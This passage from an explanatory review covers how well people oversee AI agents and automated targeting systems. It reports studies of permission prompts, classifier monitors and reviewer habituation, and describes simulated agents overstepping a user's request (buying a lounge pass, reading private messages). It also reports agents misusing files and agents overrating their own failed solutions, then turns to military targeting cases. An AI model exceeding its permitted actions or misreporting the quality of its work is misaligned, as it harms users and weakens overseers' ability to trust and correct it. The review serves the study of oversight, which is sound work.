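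The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

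In the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record of the agent's work. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
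| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People made two more correct judgements in 48 with the checklist, which is no meaningful improvement. They also caught errors faster, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The largest effect was a rise in confidence among people who had accepted a wrong answer, and even that was only just distinguishable from zero.

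The ticks may have caused some of this false confidence. A requirement got a green tick if the agent reported it as met, even when the agent was wrong. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident".

People's confidence can also stay high when a task gets harder. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

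Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, yet confidence stayed about the same. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, they saw the results of their first three solutions. They then fixed 51% of defects, up from 28%, but their confidence was no better calibrated.

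Few of the failures came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but often in ways that couldn't have exposed the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't show this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

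Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time on repairs, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence ratings. People who fixed one silent defect and missed the other generally rated themselves as more thorough on the one they fixed. Designers who want to know whether reviewers have checked something might do better to ask how thoroughly they checked it than how confident they are.

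A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the evidence that this effect fades as suggestive.

### Letting people set rules in advance

If people review poorly when prompts keep coming, they might do better to decide once, before the agent starts, what it may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private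 messages.

Some participants approved or denied each action themselves. For others, a language model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. A third group set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | All overreaching actions blocked |
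|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Model decides what to ask | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the resulting requests. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. For private information, "never" would have blocked only overreaching actions that day, but just 10 of 35 people chose it.

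The 67% isn't directly comparable with the other approval rates because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts. The last column includes everyone, so it is a fairer comparison. After statistical correction, the rules group did reliably worse than people who approved every action, but not reliably worse than those with the model.

Approving overreach in this study also wasn't always a mistake. Between 84% and 100% of people who saw the prompt let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The three approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61% when that action is excluded. But participants in the rules group approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

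These participants came closer than most to deciding in seconds. Those who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, although they were under no time pressure. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, by their own report, so users' satisfaction with a permission system is poor evidence that it protects them.

### One dangerous prompt among many

In all these experiments, bad actions were common enough for people to expect them. Anthropic tested a rarer danger before making auto mode the default in its coding agent. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a program that blocks actions it flags as risky. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt.

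Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped 45% of harmful requests even with the short description. The two studies used different people and prompts, but much of the gap may come from how often people saw something harmful.

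Habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. They may have brought the habit of approving from other software. Mistakes also had few consequences for them, because they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. The test came from a company with a product to promote, so the gap between people and the classifier deserves more caution than the general finding that people approve too readily.

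Real users of the same agent approve nearly all permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. People may be more likely to read a plan because it describes what the agent intends to achieve and presumably appears less often than a prompt for a single command. However, users may reject a plan simply because they want something done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger.

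Many users no longer see some prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly.

### Did reviewers relax, or did the code improve?

Records of real work cover longer periods than any of these experiments. Programmers usually propose changes to shared software through a pull request, which somebody reviews before the code is merged. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

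The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews, ordered by each reviewer's experience, to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The researchers think habituation fits this pattern best.

Better code would produce the same trend, and the agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues found that the typical pull request didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't approving more just because they had less to read. Reviewers also weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 31% in January to 42% in July.

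The comparison with human code is inconclusive, because the result would be the same if agents had improved and people hadn't. Fewer comments could also mean there were fewer faults to comment on. A reviewer's accumulated experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but both increase together for any one person, so their effects are hard to separate.

Data on reviewers who had handled several agents are somewhat better evidence of habituation. Their approval rates rose by similar amounts, about 9 or 10 points, for Copilot, Devin and Codex, which come from different companies. If better code were the whole explanation, all three agents would have had to improve by similar amounts, which is possible but would be a coincidence. The study can't test this directly because it has no measure of code quality, such as the number of bugs that later appeared in approved code.

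Haste alone doesn't explain the review times either. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That includes waiting time, so a reviewer could leave a request overnight and then approve it after a glance. A growing backlog could explain both the longer waits and the shorter comments, but nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading.

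Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests. This looks like a gradual drift toward approval, much weaker than the near-automatic approval of Claude Code's prompts.

### Reports of what went wrong

AI agents can misuse files when people stop reviewing their actions or can't understand what they are reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public user reports of agents misusing files, and counts problems with user review as a cause in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, approval prompts had shown commands whose effects users couldn't work out. Some reports involved both.

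These counts don't measure how often approval goes wrong, because people rarely post about approvals that cause no harm. Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether users recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss.

They propose a modified file system, YoloFS, that lets the agent work on files but holds its changes until the user accepts them. The reviewer sees which files the agent altered instead of guessing from a command. The researchers tried it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage themselves in eight, and in the other three the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject.

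This approach removes much of the uncertainty that a prompt would otherwise have to convey. It doesn't work for leaks, because nobody can undo an agent or an attacker seeing a password. YoloFS therefore still asks for approval before the agent reads sensitive files.

### Risk scores on approval screens

None of the screens in these experiments showed the probability of harm or how often similar actions had turned out badly. The experiments are therefore evidence about what a prompt should describe and how often it should appear, but not about whether it should express risk in words, percentages or counts.

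At least one product has started to show risk. GitHub (2026) has added an experimental feature to Copilot in the VS Code editor that labels requests to run commands with an AI-generated risk level and a short safety explanation. The level could help people notice an unusual command among dozens of routine ones. But "high risk" might mean that harm is likely or that it would be severe, and a reviewer with a few seconds can't tell which. The label alone also doesn't show how often commands marked "high" have proved harmful.

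A score also needs a better source than the agent's opinion of its own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex examined the same model's finished solutions to 100 programming tasks. On average they gave a 73% chance of success, but only 35% of the solutions had succeeded. Telling agents to look for bugs, rather than to verify that the work was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points, which would still leave a large gap. Token probabilities may not be a better source. *CURA* (2026), which develops alarms for agents that operate computers, found that these probabilities didn't predict which runs would fail.

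A separate monitor has a more promising record. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the company's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At those rates, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one block in six would be correct. A prompt could show that figure, although 52 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely.

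Hossain and colleagues' monitor can also return a verdict of "unknown" when there isn't enough evidence to judge an action. They suggest sending those cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. In their test, the monitor returned "unknown" for 6 of 120 violations and 2 of 120 harmless actions. Those numbers are small, but the higher rate among violations is a reason not to present "unknown" as neutral.

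Risk scores can also help decide whether to ask a reviewer at all. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes scoring each action before it runs, on factors such as what it does, how sensitive the data are and whether untrusted content may have influenced it. High-scoring actions would need extra approval, and fixed rules would still forbid some actions outright. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, no commercial product used screening that adapts to risk, though auto mode now does something close to it. The paper also cites a simpler method, letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer), which cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

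Screening changes the proportion of prompts that concern overreaching actions, and reviewers may not realise it. In Yan's experiment, the proportion was 7 of 18 when people saw everything and 7 of 10 when the model chose what to ask. People should have been warier of the second set, but they approved 46% of its overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the first. The descriptions on the prompts were the same in both. A line such as "7 of the last 10 requests like this went beyond what you asked for" would at least have shown them that the odds had changed.

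## Case reports from military targeting

Soldiers were approving machines' judgements at speed long before AI agents existed, and some of their mistakes led to official inquiries or detailed press investigations. These cases involve trained reviewers and real consequences, which experiments rarely have. But people investigate a strike because it went wrong, so the cases don't show how often similar reviews go right, and they include no comparable group that saw a different display. Most of the displays are also secret, so it is often unclear what the reviewer knew.

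### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them with software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the fullest public account of what a battery crew saw. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the battery's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the crew. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

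The account mentions no likelihood, confidence level or alternative explanation on the screen, yet there were good reasons for doubt. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just the known Iraqi threat, so a descending Tornado could meet them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The battery couldn't check a second, unencrypted IFF code because it didn't have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

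Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The British inquiry thought that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, which presumably includes the missile's flight.

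The US investigation blamed the aircraft's failed transponder and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is compatible with the British board's findings, because the board thought the procedures were part of the problem.

Crews should have been more doubtful, because enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It also found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as many training exercises had already shown. If only 1 friendly sortie in 1,000 had failed to answer, that would have been about 41 sorties, compared with nine enemy missiles. A missing reply was therefore much weaker evidence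 of an enemy than it seemed.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's friendly fire rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft out of 11 targets. The other nine targets were real threats, but all were ballistic missiles, so the crews' overall accuracy of 82% is little guide to whether a symbol for an anti-radiation missile was correct.

Even with a good estimate, the battery's operators would have faced a hard decision, and the Tornado's crew would still have been at risk. If losing the battery is five times as bad as losing a friendly aircraft, the operators should fire when the chance of a real missile is above 17%. The screen would have had to show the likelihood well enough for them to judge within a minute whether it was above that threshold.

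Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), so having more reviewers didn't prevent its loss. Some crews already had reason to distrust their screens. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, as saying that operators saw targets that didn't exist and friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles.

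The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were poorly suited to the war. The system was largely automatic because its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. These changes might have helped, but tighter classification criteria or a working IFF system could have prevented the Tornado's misclassification without any change to the displays.

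### The claims about Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000. The army had approved the system's wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found about 90% of them correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

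The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and its own rules. The scores, the screens and the sample are not public, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

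If the officers are right, the 90% was at least a positive predictive value, not an overall accuracy rate. But 10% of 37,000 would still be 3,700 people marked by mistake. Checking the target's sex would remove few of them, because most would presumably be men too.

The 90% figure would also stop being valid if the definition of a militant changed. One of the officers said the numbers changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Lowering the cut-off adds people with weaker evidence against them, so a figure from an earlier sample would probably overstate how often the new marks were right.

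The officers knew the error rate and their commanders had accepted it, so a lack of that information doesn't explain what the officers describe. Showing them each person's score might have helped them find the weakest cases, but only if they had the time and authority to reject those cases.

### Maven in Somalia and Syria

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that applies computer vision to drone and satellite footage. The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines the programme's results with other intelligence. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examines Project Maven's early use in Somalia, where US forces introduced it in December 2017. He reports that civilian harm increased and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it.

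An increase in harm doesn't show that Maven caused it. The number of strikes Maven assisted is still classified, and more strikes or looser rules would also put more civilians at risk. The analysis is a reason to doubt claims that Maven made strikes safer, but a weaker reason to blame it for particular deaths.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

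There is no public information on how long the commander had or what Maven displayed. But Maven could have correctly identified a vehicle with 99% confidence without any evidence that the men inside were fighters. A display should therefore show exactly what its confidence refers to, such as "vehicle: 99%; occupants: unknown".

By 2024, US forces were using Maven on a larger scale. After strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that February, Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped identify "where there might be threats", according to Airwars. Nobody has published whether the people who approved the strikes were shown how uncertain those identifications were.

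### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the US and Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian naval installation and had been inside its perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. US databases still listed the school as part of the military site.

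Many people at first blamed AI for the deadly strike on a school in Iran, because Maven was helping planners choose targets and included Anthropic's Claude. But officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the site probably came from a target list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt its label unless they compared current and older satellite photos.

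According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a tool that had no link to the main target database. Other people reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated the entry. Haste therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may have removed the last chance to catch the mistake.

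The Decoder also cites a report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall had been up for years and playground markings were visible. The imagery may therefore have shown a school, in which case the label was a more serious problem than the imagery.

Three sources later told CNN that senior officials had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, 2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and that officials bypassed them for "expediency".

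*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based partly on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. The headline mentions only AI, but the article describes outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, and Maven had helped cut hours of work to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

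The claim that officials bypassed an alert is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system raised no alarm. Perhaps the platform warned senior officials about the list as a whole, but the staff working in Maven saw no warning about this building. If so, the people who knew the data were old were not examining the site.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the company was to blame.

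The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek, so the detailed explanations still rest mainly on unnamed sources. Lawmakers said in an article carried by Egypt Independent that an outside officer submitted a first version of the investigation in April and that Central Command held on to it. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had not ordered the usual review of the intelligence.

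### Old data and low confidence

A confidence score doesn't usually measure the age of the data. Suppose an analyst was 95% sure in 2013 that a building was military. Unless somebody changes the entry, the database will still show 95% after the building becomes a school, and a reviewer will read the score as current.

If a share r of sites changes use each year, and none changes back, the chance that the label is still right after t years is

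chance today = original chance × (1 − r)^t

If 2% of correct labels became wrong each year (an invented figure), a label that the analyst had been 95% sure of would have a 73% chance of being correct after 13 years. About 270 of 1,000 such labels would be wrong, though most of the mislabeled sites would not be schools.

Old data and low confidence also need different remedies. An analyst with a blurred photograph may need a better source or a colleague's opinion, while one with a sharp photograph from 2013 needs a new photograph, and comparing it with the old one may take only minutes. Analysts can rate their confidence when they write an assessment, but the data keep ageing afterwards, so software has to update the warning about the data's age, for example to "Last checked 13 years ago".

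### Which mistakes a better display could have changed

Public accounts often treat these cases as one problem of people trusting machines too much, but the causes differ:

| Case | Information about confidence | Age of the data | Time and authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A missile symbol with no sign of doubt | Current | About a minute, with training to trust the system |
| Lavender, as the officers describe it | A known error rate of about 10% | Unclear | About 20 seconds, with approval to rely on the system |
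| Syria, 2019 | Not public | Current | Not public |
| Minab, 2026 | Not public | A label roughly ten years out of date | Minutes instead of hours, and officials bypassed warnings |

Of these cases, the Tornado is the one where a better display is most likely to have helped. The crew had a minute, and the symbol gave no indication of the most plausible alternative, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. A line such as "No IFF reply. Friendly aircraft often fail to reply." takes about two seconds to read. It might have persuaded the crew to wait for the software to reclassify the track, though they would also have had to set aside their training while a missile seemed to be heading for them.

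At Minab, a date beside the label could have prompted somebody to look at a current photograph. Showing the analyst's 2019 note would have been better, but the military would have had to connect the two systems. If CNN's sources are right, however, officials had a warning and went ahead. An alert about the whole list may also have been too general to draw attention to one building. Software could instead hold any target with an old label until somebody rechecks it, but that only works if commanders can't easily switch off the hold to save time.

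Few people also had the authority to object. Erfan writes that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian harm official reviewed the site. The Decoder reports that formal vetting of the intelligence on a target is optional, and that it is unclear whether anyone requested it in this case. The British officials in the CETaS exercise were much more cautious, but they did not have to work through a list of 1,000 targets.

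Of these cases, a better display would probably have made the least difference to the Lavender officers. By their own account, they knew that about one mark in ten was wrong and had 20 seconds to review each one. People in experiments also follow more bad advice when hurried, but these officers were working under a policy that accepted the errors. To change the outcome, commanders would have had to set a stricter standard of proof and give reviewers enough time to apply it.
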